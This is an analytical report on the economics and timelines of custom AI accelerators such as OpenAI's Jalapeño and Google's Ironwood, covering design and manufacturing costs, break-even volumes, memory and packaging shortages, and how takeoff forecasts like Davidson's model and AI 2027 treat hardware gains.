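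These experiments make it likely that AI will shorten design a lot further. Models are improving quickly from one generation to the next, and better models and stricter scoring could reduce the remaining problems, such as missing features and weak tests. OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading seller of design software, are also training a model to use Synopsys's tools for design and verification. This work does not shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory.

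### The shortest possible schedule

Even if an AI system could produce a perfect design instantly, the first chips would take 20 to 26 weeks to arrive: 14 to 20 weeks for the factory to make the wafers and another six for packaging and testing. The time to a working fleet depends on how much risk the company takes.

| Plan | Calculation (weeks) | Time from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Order the whole fleet at tape-out and start using it three weeks after it arrives | 20–26 + 3 | 5 to 7 months |
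| Test samples for two months, then order the fleet | 20–26 + 9 + 20–26 | 11 to 14 months |
| The same, but the samples reveal a serious error and the company has to repeat the first round | 2 × (20–26 + 9) + 20–26 | 18 to 22 months |

The three weeks in the first plan are about what Google needed for its first TPU. A company that followed this plan would risk the entire order on a design that nobody had tested in silicon. If 240,000 chips came back with an error that software couldn't work around, all of them would be useless. Better verification would reduce that risk, and it may be where AI saves the most time, because it could let a company skip the second trip through the factory.

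OpenAI's schedule for Jalapeño is close to the second plan, with about 14 months between tape-out and first deployment. Design took about 16 of the project's 30 months, so by Amdahl's law, even cutting design time to zero would have made the project only 2.1 times as fast. Halving design time would have saved eight months and made the project 1.4 times as fast.

Companies can shorten the factory steps a little. A wafer spends much of its time waiting for machines, so a factory can speed up a small batch of samples by moving it to the front of every queue. It can't do this for a whole fleet, because the other wafers would then have to wait. If the error is only in the upper wiring, the factory can save most of the processing time by finishing wafers it held back before those layers were added, as it does when Taalas changes models.

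A custom chip also keeps more of its advantage over GPUs if the schedule is shorter. If GPUs improve at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a chip designed to have five times the performance per dollar of the GPUs on sale at the start would have 2.2 times that of the GPUs on sale 30 months later. The advantage would be 3.4 times after 14 months and 4.2 times after six months.

The times in the table run only until the first large batch enters service. How quickly the fleet grows after that depends on how many wafers and how much memory the company can buy.

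## What a custom chip costs compared with buying GPUs

A developer that spends $500 million on designing its own chip might have to replace about 23,500 GPUs, worth $940 million, before it starts to save money. The largest AI companies buy far more GPUs than that, so design costs are not much of an obstacle for them. But most of their savings come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, and avoiding it doesn't increase the compute they get from each wafer or kilowatt.

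### The cost of designing a chip

Before a company has a usable chip, it has to pay engineers, license ready-made circuit blocks such as memory controllers, rent design software and order masks. It also has to write the software that will run on the chip. The most widely quoted estimates of the total cost come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS).

| Process | IBS estimate of design cost | One set of masks |
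|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $51 million | Over $1 million |
| 7 nm | $222 million | Over $10 million |
| 5 nm | $436 million to $542 million | About $30 million |
| 3 nm | $650 million | About $40 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million | |

The IBS figures appear in Semiconductor Engineering, including in *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*, and in Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The mask prices come from SemiAnalysis, except the 5-nanometre price, which Liu and colleagues used for HNLPU.

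The design cost estimates are probably too high. Semiconductor Engineering notes that IBS estimated the cost of designing a 16- or 14-nanometre chip at about $310 million in 2014, but at only $106 million in 2018. A similar reduction would lower the estimate to about $280 million for a 5-nanometre chip and perhaps $340 million for a 3-nanometre one. Companies reuse circuits, tests and software from earlier chips, and the first users of a new process pay to solve problems that later users avoid. The start-up Innovium developed its first chip with $150 million of funding.

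Masks are a small part of the total cost. Of the $725 million IBS estimates for a 2-nanometre chip, $314 million is for software and $154 million is for verification. SemiAnalysis says companies usually need several versions of a chip, each with new masks, but even a full second set at 3 nanometres would add only about 6 percent to the IBS estimate, and the months lost to making another version would probably cost more than the masks.

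OpenAI's spending on Jalapeño is not public, but a rough calculation suggests a similar order of magnitude. If each of its roughly 100 team members cost $500,000 a year, two and a half years of work would come to $125 million. Two full sets of masks would add about $80 million. Licences, design software and Broadcom's engineers would cost extra.

### The cost of making each one

According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the processor silicon is one of the cheaper parts of a GPU.

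| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 192 gigabytes of HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Processor silicon | Under $960 | Under 15% |
| Parts lost in failed packages, power supply, board and testing | Over $1,440 | Over 22% |

Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60 percent of the pieces of silicon cut from it work. A wafer has room for about 65 pieces as large as the B200's, so about 39 of them work, at a cost of $436 each. A B200 needs two, which together cost $872. Its memory costs more than three times as much, at around $15 a gigabyte.

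This limits how much a designer can save by simplifying the processor. Even if the processor's silicon were free, a B200 would still cost at least 85 percent as much to make. A better processor lowers the cost of AI work mainly by getting more tokens out of the same expensive memory, as Jalapeño's designers tried to do. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025 across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

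Most AI developers also pay a design partner. Google designs its TPUs, and Broadcom does the physical layout, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data estimates that an Ironwood TPU costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it. After manufacturing costs, Broadcom would keep about 60 percent of the price as gross margin. Amazon does more of the work itself and pays only about $4,000 for a Trainium2.

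According to TechCentral, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told Reuters that expensive memory was keeping the company's margin on custom chips below its margin on products such as network switches. Nvidia's margin is higher still. It was 74.8 percent across the whole company in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

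### A better chip or a smaller margin

A custom chip can do more work per dollar because it is better or because the seller takes less profit. The following formula separates the two:

gain in work per dollar = k × (GPU's manufacturing cost / custom chip's manufacturing cost) × (GPU's markup / custom chip's markup)

Here k is the custom chip's throughput divided by the GPU's, and the markup is the price divided by the manufacturing cost. The table applies the formula to Ironwood and the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200. It uses a GPU price of $32,000, which corresponds to Epoch AI's estimate of an 80 percent margin on the chip alone.

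| | Blackwell GPU | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $6,400 | $5,000 |
| Price to the buyer | $32,000 | $12,000 |
| Markup | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| Peak arithmetic speed | 1 | 0.9 |

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts Ironwood's speed about 10 percent below the GB200's. At that speed, Google gets 2.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar from Ironwood as from the GB200. The smaller markup accounts for a factor of 2.1 and the chip itself for only 1.15. The split depends on uncertain prices, but no plausible price would make the chip's own share large.

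Avoiding Nvidia's margin can't produce a tenfold gain either. If that margin is 80 percent, a company that bought Nvidia's GPUs at manufacturing cost would get five times as many for its money. The gain in compute per dollar of total spending would be smaller, because the company would still have to pay for networks, buildings and electricity.

A company can sometimes get part of this saving without using a custom chip. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia fleet before it deployed any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. In their view, Nvidia prefers to invest in large customers rather than cut its prices openly. The saving meant OpenAI could afford more GPUs, but each one did the same amount of work and used the same power.

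### Comparisons of whole systems

Buyers care most about total cost of ownership, which includes buying, powering, housing and maintaining the hardware over its working life. The table's first two rows are calculated from Patel and colleagues' cost estimates and the 10 percent difference in peak speed. The other Ironwood rows come from tests that SemiAnalysis described as the first by a third party.

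| Comparison | Whose cost | Work per dollar relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood and GB200, peak arithmetic | Google's | 1.6 times |
| Ironwood and GB200, peak arithmetic | A cloud customer's | 1.3 times |
| Ironwood and B200, at 20 tokens a second per user | Google's | 1.77 times |
| Ironwood and B200, at 20 tokens a second per user | A customer's | 1.50 times |
| Ironwood and B200, at 100 tokens a second per user | A customer's | 1.23 times |
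| Ironwood and B300, at 20 tokens a second per user | A customer's | 1.96 times |
| Jalapeño and Vera Rubin | OpenAI's | About equal |

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* finds that Ironwood's lead over the B200 rises from 50 to 77 percent, for the same chips and test, when the calculation uses Google's own cost instead of a customer's. The higher figure is relevant to whether Google should have built the TPU, while a company deciding whether to rent one would use the lower figure.

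These tests also favour the TPU in their choice of number format. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains that Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit numbers, so both chips used 8-bit ones. Running a model with 4-bit weights could get more from the B200, and Ironwood's lead would then shrink or disappear.

Tan claimed that Jalapeño offers roughly 50 percent cost savings over typical AI GPUs (Quartz, 2026), which would mean about twice as much work per dollar. Tan was selling the chip, but the number is believable, because a 60 percent margin instead of Nvidia's 75 to 80 percent would by itself make a chip with the same manufacturing cost 38 to 50 percent cheaper. Shan and colleagues also attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's lower margin. They found that Jalapeño produced about as many tokens per dollar as Vera Rubin, but only Rubin was using multi-token prediction,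 so Jalapeño should pull ahead once it uses the same method.

Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's peak speed at a fifth of the price or less, so it provides over three times as much peak arithmetic per dollar spent on chips. SemiAnalysis says Trainium2 trails Nvidia's systems in many ways but offers more memory bandwidth per dollar of total cost of ownership. That bandwidth suits Anthropic's heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a lot of text and learns from how well it did.

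### The break-even volume

Suppose a developer needs as much computing as N GPUs can provide. At a price of p each, the GPUs cost N × p. If a custom chip has k times the throughput of a GPU, the developer needs N/k of them at a unit cost of c, plus the one-off cost F. The two options cost the same when

N × p = F + N × c/k

which gives

N = F / (p − c/k)

For example, suppose F is $500 million, p is $40,000, c is $15,000 and k is 0.8. The custom hardware that replaces one GPU costs $15,000/0.8 = $18,750, which saves $21,250 per GPU. The developer breaks even after replacing about 23,500 GPUs, which takes about 29,400 custom chips. If k were below 0.375, the custom hardware would cost more than the GPU it replaces, and the developer could not break even at any volume.

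Estimates for Ironwood give a similar result. With the full IBS figure of $650 million, a GPU price of $32,000, a chip price of $12,000 and a k of 0.9, the break-even volume is about 35,000 GPUs. Prices for complete systems give almost the same volume. Patel and colleagues value 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, and Epoch AI quotes $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU for a GB200 rack.

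Google passes this threshold easily. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, so Google's break-even order would equal four or five days of shipments. Spread over that quarter's chips, $650 million is about $800 per chip. A start-up that needs 5,000 GPUs would lose most of its design budget.

The next table changes one thing at a time in the first example. The rows on running costs assume four years of use and $2,000 a year per kilowatt for power, cooling and space. They also assume that a GPU and its share of the server together draw 1.5 kilowatts.

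| Change to the example | Break-even volume (GPUs) |
|---|---|
| None | 23,500 |
| Running costs included, custom chip draws 1 kilowatt | 21,500 |
| Running costs included, custom chip draws 1.5 kilowatts | 27,400 |
| Nvidia cuts its price by 30 percent | 54,000 |
| Custom chips last two years and GPUs four | 200,000 |
| The same, and the replacement chips need a second design | 400,000 |
| GPUs improve for 30 months before the chip arrives | Never |
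| AI reduces the one-off cost to $50 million | 2,400 |

Running costs matter less than the chip's useful life. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years. If the custom chips last only half as long, the developer needs twice as many to do the same work, which cuts the saving per GPU replaced from $21,250 to $2,500. Ironwood's lower price leaves more room for error, since the same shorter life would raise its break-even volume from 35,000 to about 122,000 GPUs.

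The "never" row is based on Epoch AI's rate of GPU improvement and the assumption that Nvidia charges the same for the better GPU. k then falls from 0.8 to 0.35, below the minimum of 0.375, so the designers have to aim to match the GPU that Nvidia will be selling when their chip is ready.

Cheaper design would help small buyers most. Google would save little even if AI removed the entire one-off cost, because it already spreads that cost over so many chips. If that cost were $50 million, a company replacing a few thousand GPUs could afford its own design. AI-assisted design might lead to many more kinds of chip, each for a narrower job, without making the largest fleets much cheaper.

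### Paying for lost flexibility

A change in AI models can end a custom chip's useful life early. If there is a 20 percent chance at the end of each year that a new kind of model makes the chip worthless, a chip that would otherwise last four years has an expected life of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 years. The break-even volume in the example then rises from 23,500 to about 34,000, which is a modest increase for a large buyer. The effect is severe for a hardwired chip that is useful for only one year. To match a GPU that lasts four years, it must do four times as much work each year per dollar, before counting the cost of design.

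Few custom chips become worthless suddenly, because their owners can keep running older models on them or give them less demanding work. GPUs lose value too, but their owners can use them for many other jobs, and another company may want to buy them.

Custom chips may also limit which kinds of AI model a company develops, a drawback that doesn't appear in its accounts. In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Neural networks are an example, since researchers had worked out the main methods decades before GPUs made them practical. A company with a million chips designed for transformers has a strong reason to reject a different kind of model that runs badly on them, even if it would be better on suitable hardware. Its researchers may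 never learn that the model is better, because they can't test it at a large scale.

The usual reply is that transformers have been stable enough to justify the risk. They date from 2017 and still dominate, so the basic design has outlasted several generations of chips. TechCentral reports that OpenAI's Richard Ho expects Jalapeño to run "all kind of future iterations" of language models well.

The TPU's history supports that reply, with some qualifications. Until 2023, Google's main AI work was recommending content and advertisements, which needs less arithmetic for each byte of data than language models do. Its TPUs therefore had much lower peak speeds than Nvidia's best GPUs of the time. According to Patel and colleagues, Google changed direction with the next generation, Trillium, by making each multiplier grid four times as large. But Trillium had only two stacks of HBM, which made it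 hard for inexperienced users to run language models on it. Ironwood fixed the memory problem but lacked 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's GPUs already had. Wrong guesses like these reduced the chips' performance somewhat, but the chips remained useful because all the models still relied on matrix multiplication.

A new model can also require new software even when the hardware suits it. Google doesn't share its excellent internal tools for the TPU, so outside customers get worse performance unless they have engineers like Anthropic's, some of whom worked on TPU software at Google. AI is reducing the work needed to write this software. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding model wrote efficient code to run DeepSeek R1's form of attention on Jalapeño without help from the company's specialists.

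The hardware lottery is therefore a reason to expect a programmable accelerator to have a somewhat shorter useful life, which large buyers can afford. It is a much stronger argument against chips that run only transformers or only one model.

### More designs do not mean more chips

The break-even formula assumes that a developer can buy as many chips as it wants, which is often not true in 2026. Most custom accelerators use the same advanced wafers, packaging and HBM as GPUs, so each custom chip made may mean one fewer GPU.

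Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's CoWoS packaging process joins the processor and the HBM on a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all of its capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data. The four companies still use 80 to 85 percent of it.

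Memory then became the tightest constraint. The same four companies used almost all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and factory capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the increase came from long-term memory contracts.

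A company with a new chip has to compete with those contracts. Tom's Hardware wrote in 2025 that OpenAI faced this problem, noting that Broadcom controls neither the packaging nor the memory. A good supply agreement could still give OpenAI more chips than Nvidia would sell it. Other buyers would then get fewer, and the world's total would stay about the same until the suppliers expanded.

The saving on Nvidia's margin has the same limitation. A single developer that pays less per chip can buy more chips, but if every developer paid less, they would all have more money to bid for the same memory, and memory makers would probably take much of the saving by charging higher prices. Some of this may already be happening, since Nvidia expects rising component costs to reduce its own margin to 71 or 72 percent in the following quarter.

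A custom design relieves the shortage if it gets more work from each unit of the scarcest part. When that part is electricity, tokens per kilowatt can matter more than the chip's price. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power, not money, and designed Jalapeño accordingly. Jensen Huang, who was then running Nvidia, similarly argued in 2026 that choosing the wrong chip because it is cheaper makes no sense when power is limited. He was defending expensive GPUs, but his reasoning applies equally to an efficient custom chip.

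Another way to relieve the shortage is to design chips without scarce parts such as HBM. Designers could get more wafers for these chips by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, since AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. Cerebras's wafer-sized processors don't use HBM, but each holds only 44 gigabytes of memory. At Epoch AI's estimate of $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer, the silicon alone costs about $400 per gigabyte, compared with $15 for HBM.

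The quantities are an even bigger problem. At $15 a gigabyte, the $11.2 billion HBM market of late 2025 comes to about 750 million gigabytes per quarter. Replacing 1 percent of that with on-chip memory like Cerebras's would take 170,000 wafers, more than a quarter of the world's 5-nanometre output. A developer might need fewer gigabytes of on-chip memory than of HBM because it is so much faster, but if many companies switched, the shortage would still move from memory to wafers. Those wafers are getting scarcer anyway, as Nvidia's Rubin and other new AI chips move to 3-nanometre processes.

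Hardwired weights take up much less silicon. At HNLPU's density, a 5-nanometre wafer could hold about 230 gigabytes of weights and the circuits that multiply by them, before losses to defects. That works out to roughly $75 a gigabyte. HNLPU still needs HBM for long conversations. Taalas's HC1 needs no HBM, and its 6-nanometre process is older than the ones Nvidia, Google and Amazon use for their leading AI chips. If factories have spare capacity on that process, each HC1 adds to the world's supply of AI computing without using parts that could have gone into a GPU, but only for work that a small, fixed model can do.

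## What models of AI progress make of custom chips

Forecasters use growth models to turn assumptions about chips, software and spending into dates. These dates are weaker evidence than measurements of a real chip, because assuming a tenfold gain will produce faster progress in the model whether or not engineers can build the chip. Models are more useful for estimating how much a given gain would matter. In the compute forecast behind the scenario AI 2027, custom chips play a small role, raising the efficiency of the average AI chip made in 2027 by about 9 percent.

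### Three feedback loops

Forethought describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems find better methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, they take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories. Each loop has its own delay. Training a new model takes about three months, making a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

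Developers would therefore start with software and move on to chips as software gains ran out. Among the hardware options, they would try new chip designs early, because a factory can often start on a new design without waiting for new machines. The first chips would still take the usual 20 to 26 weeks to arrive.

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Forethought puts the chance that a loop would accelerate at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology alone and 75 percent for the two together. A switch to custom chips would do little to keep a loop accelerating, because continued acceleration requires repeated gains. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the largest gain from better chip design usually came once, with the first move to a new kind of chip.

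Forethought also estimates that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, derive this figure from the energy each operation uses. Chips today do about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10. That would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, or 3 million times today's figure. Current chip technology can provide only about a 200-fold improvement, and the rest would need new technology.

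Davidson and colleagues do not give specialisation a separate share. Their measure counts only arithmetic, so it leaves out much of what a custom chip offers. For example, Jalapeño does almost the same amount of arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's Rubin but has 1.8 times the memory bandwidth per watt.

Forethought equates the six orders of magnitude with about two jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, a tenfold gain would equal about a third of a jump if it applied to everything a developer does.

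### Hardware in Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. The median answer is about three years. The model follows the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

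In Davidson's model, custom chips would count as a gain in computing per dollar, which the model predicts from research spending. Historically, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brought roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so the model would produce one when cumulative spending had risen by 58 percent. Cumulative spending has recently grown by about 5 percent a year, and at that rate the rise would take nine years. A custom chip that trained models ten times as cheaply and arrived in three years would therefore be well ahead of the trend.

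An inference chip would change the result much less. Davidson calculates that a developer with enough compute to train an AI able to do all cognitive work could also run about 10 trillion copies of it. A shortage of chips for running AI therefore rarely holds up automation in the simulations. Inference chips could matter more, however, because a model that thinks for longer can match one from a larger training run. In Davidson's example, 100 times as much thinking makes up for a training run a tenth of the size, so a hundredfold gain in inference compute would be equivalent to a tenfold gain in training compute.

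The model also includes a delay between hardware research and new chips. Davidson's best guess is one year, averaged across improvements that need a new factory and designs that existing factories can make. The fast case has no delay, which is too optimistic for a custom chip. One year is close to the 11 to 14 months that a cautious company needs after tape-out, but new chips then take months or years to become a large share of the world's total. Neither this delay nor the return on hardware research is among the seven assumptions that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed.

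Davidson guesses that unlimited AI researchers could speed up hardware research about 100-fold before a lack of equipment held them back. Human effort would expand more slowly. In his post on the main lessons of this research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that new staff may need years before they can contribute to the most advanced hardware research.

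### The inference chip in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Its assumptions about computing power come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected chip efficiency (arithmetic per unit of silicon) to rise 1.35-fold a year and the total area of AI chips produced to rise 1.65-fold a year.

In this forecast, leading AI companies automate the design of specialised chips in 2027 and start making large numbers of them for inference. But the average AI chip made that year is only 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. Dean argued that the difference would be small because efficiency gains keep getting harder to find and companies would use most of their AI researchers for other work.

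Dean imagined a specialised chip with as much silicon as 60 H100s, memory bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, and a cost of $600,000. For a large Nvidia GPU of the same year, Dean assumed 19.2 terabytes a second for $100,000. The custom chip would provide about six times as much memory bandwidth per dollar, though part of that gain would come from avoiding Nvidia's margin. It would do as much arithmetic as 100 H100s, or 1.7 times as much as an H100 for the same amount of silicon. This is below the average of 2.4 that such chips were supposed to raise, so the two parts of the forecast are hard to reconcile.

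Hardware has followed the forecast fairly closely. OpenAI announced Jalapeño in June 2026 and plans most of its deployment for 2027. The chip in Dean's forecast has 12 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each H100's worth of silicon. Jalapeño has 15.4 on a single large piece of silicon, and its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is also about 1.7 times the H100's. The 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips that OpenAI was discussing in December would have a combined bandwidth of about 3.7 million terabytes a second. Dean expected a leading company to use 2.9 million for its AI researchers in early 2027 and 7.2 million by the end of the year.

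But the cause was different. OpenAI started on Jalapeño in 2024, long before AI could automate chip design, and relied on experienced engineers and Broadcom. Dean had noticed the hiring of Google's TPU designers and treated it as an early sign. A company can evidently have a custom chip by 2027 without the automated research in the scenario.

The world's computing capacity has grown a little faster than the 2.25-fold a year that Dean forecast. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The difference between these two rates fits Dean's view that arithmetic is a poor measure of inference, but it is weak evidence about custom chips because GPUs make up most of the hardware.

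AI progress has been somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace. By August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The title of its November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests that the group has since become more confident about the original dates.

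The forecasting model in the August update leaves out automated hardware research. One author thought that including it would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. Automated hardware research would do less to shorten a takeoff that lasts only months, because factories take that long to deliver the first chips. The update also added the time needed to retrain a model with new methods, and this alone made very fast takeoffs less likely.

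### When AI makes specialising cheap

Companies specialise when the gain exceeds the cost, so if AI made specialising very cheap, far more narrow designs would be worth making. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) tested this idea on software.

The researchers chose SAT solvers, programs that take a formula made of true-or-false variables and look for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers turn many problems into such formulas, including checks on circuits and software, and usually run the same few general-purpose solvers on all of them. The researchers took 189 families of formulas, grouped by origin, and had a coding agent write a new solver from scratch for each family. The agent could test its solver repeatedly on 80 percent of a family's formulas. The researchers held back the other 20 percent to check whether the solver also worked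 on formulas that the agent had not used to develop it.

A solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 to make on average, so the whole set cost about $7,000. The new solvers were on average 12 times as fast as the best of four competition winners, or 5 times as fast including the time to check the answers. The new solver was worse than the best old one on 36 percent of families, but on 14 percent it was at least 100 times as fast, even with checking. A general-purpose solver built from more than 100 early versions won the SAT track of the field's 2026 competition.

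Many of the solvers used a completely different method from their predecessors. One family of formulas described ways to place rooks on a chessboard. Its solver detected this pattern, found that there were more rooks than rows, and gave the answer without a search.

Green and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of specialisation: varied workloads, a measurable goal and answers that a computer can check efficiently. Chips for language models meet these conditions less well. A SAT solver can skip most of the work if it recognises the problem, but a chip running a given language model has to do nearly all the same multiplications as a GPU. The agent could also measure each attempt quickly and try again, while a chip designer has to rely on simulations until the first chips arrive.

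Mistakes are also far more expensive in hardware. If a solver gives a wrong answer, the checker catches it and the user can run another solver, but an error in a circuit can ruin a whole production run. Even if the designs were free and had no errors, the masks for 189 different chips at 5 nanometres would cost about $5.7 billion, at $30 million a set. Each chip would also sit idle whenever nobody needed its particular job, whereas the 189 solvers can share one computer.

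Taalas has come closest to specialising chips cheaply, because it changes only two layers of wiring for each model. The SAT results apply more directly to the software that runs on programmable chips. OpenAI's models already write such software for Jalapeño, and the same methods work on GPUs. Cheap specialisation may therefore first improve the performance of GPUs that companies already own, which would raise the baseline that any new chip has to beat.

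### How a delay shrinks the lead

Suppose a planned chip would do G times as much work per dollar as today's GPU. If GPUs improve r-fold a year and the chip arrives T years from now, its lead over the GPUs then on sale will be

G / r^T

Dean uses an r of about 1.4 for arithmetic per dollar, which is close to Epoch AI's measured trend. Inference may be improving faster, because in Epoch AI's November figures, capacity for running agents grew 1.8 times as much as capacity for arithmetic. Multiplying 1.4 by 1.8 gives an r of about 2.5. This is probably too high for GPUs alone, since the growth may include custom chips and better software, but it is a useful high estimate.

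All but the first of the delays in the table come from real schedules. The first, six months, is how long a company would need if AI immediately gave it a perfect design and it ordered the whole fleet without testing. OpenAI allowed 30 months from its first hiring to first deployment, including 14 months after tape-out. Microsoft's Maia 100 took about four and a half years.

| Delay | GPU improvement per year | Lead if G = 3 | Lead if G = 10 | Lead if G = 100 |
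|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 8.5 times | 85 times |
| 14 months | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 6.8 times | 68 times |
| 30 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 4.3 times | 43 times |
| 4.5 years | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 6.3 times | 63 times |
| 30 months | 2.5 times | 0.3 times | 1.0 times | 10 times |

At the slower rate, GPUs need 3.3 years to improve threefold, so a chip with a planned threefold lead that takes 30 months to arrive would be ahead for only about nine months. Much of a hundredfold lead would remain after any of these delays, but no programmable chip measured so far comes close to that lead in total output. Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell GPUs at peak throughput was less than twofold.

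The formula understates the advantage of custom chips if G counts only the gain from specialisation. Designers can plan for the manufacturing process and memory that will be available when the chip is ready, as OpenAI did with HBM4, so improvements in either help the custom chip as much as the GPU.

### How much of a fleet would benefit

A better chip helps only with the kinds of work it can run. Dean estimated how a leading AI company would divide its computing among tasks in late 2027, and called this part of the forecast a best guess.

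| Work | Share of computing | Suitability for an inference chip |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on new methods and designs | 35% | Poor, because the models keep changing and many need training |
| Generating training data | 22% | Good |
| Training | 20% | Poor, except when a model generates text to learn from |
| Serving customers | 13% | Good |
| Running AI researchers | 6% | Good |
| Monitoring AI systems | 4% | Good |

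The four kinds of work that suit an inference chip make up 45 percent of the total. A programmable chip such as Jalapeño could do all four, but a hardwired chip would suit only work that uses the same model for a long time, such as monitoring or generating data with an older model.

If the company keeps the same mix of work, Amdahl's law limits the gain for the whole fleet to 1 / (0.55 + 0.45/G). A tenfold better chip would raise total output by a factor of 1.68, and a hundredfold better one by 1.80.

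Buying the chips would also take time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, so 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips would be 5 to 6 percent of its fleet. If custom chips use a share p of the fleet's power, and there is enough suitable work for all of them, they multiply total output by 1 + p × (G − 1), with G now measured per watt. The next table assumes that the company replaces 5 percent of its original fleet each year and stops once the custom chips can do all the suitable work.

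| Chip's gain on suitable work | Fleet's gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.05 times | 1.10 times | 1.20 times | 1.29 times |
| 3 times | 1.10 times | 1.20 times | 1.40 times | 1.43 times |
| 10 times | 1.45 times | 1.68 times | 1.68 times | 1.68 times |
| 100 times | 1.80 times | 1.80 times | 1.80 times | 1.80 times |

A tenfold better chip provides its full benefit at only 8 percent of the fleet, because the GPUs are then fully occupied with training and experiments. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in a year. At that rate, a 1.68-fold gain equals four and a half months of growth, and a 1.05-fold gain equals about two weeks.

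The estimate that 45 percent of the work suits an inference chip may be too low. Dean expects nearly all training in late 2027 to be post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text. If half of all training and experiments consisted of generating text, the share would rise to 72.5 percent, and an inference chip ten times better would raise total output by a factor of 2.9. Reinforcement learning needs a programmable chip, because the model's weights change throughout.

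### Whether AI research could speed up abruptly

A company in a hurry could move all its inference to tenfold better chips and give the freed GPUs to experiments. Experiments' share of the original fleet's power would rise from 35 to about 75 percent, more than doubling the number of experiments. Dean thinks experiments would be the scarce resource by then, which is why only 6 percent of the computing in the forecast goes to running AI researchers. More copies of these researchers would mostly add to research labour that was already plentiful.

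Custom chips could also make each AI researcher faster. In one of Dean's examples, 1,000 of the specialised chips run either 440,000 copies of a model at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster setting produces 93 percent fewer tokens in total, but it could be worth using for long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. It would help less with research where most of the time is spent waiting for experiments to finish.

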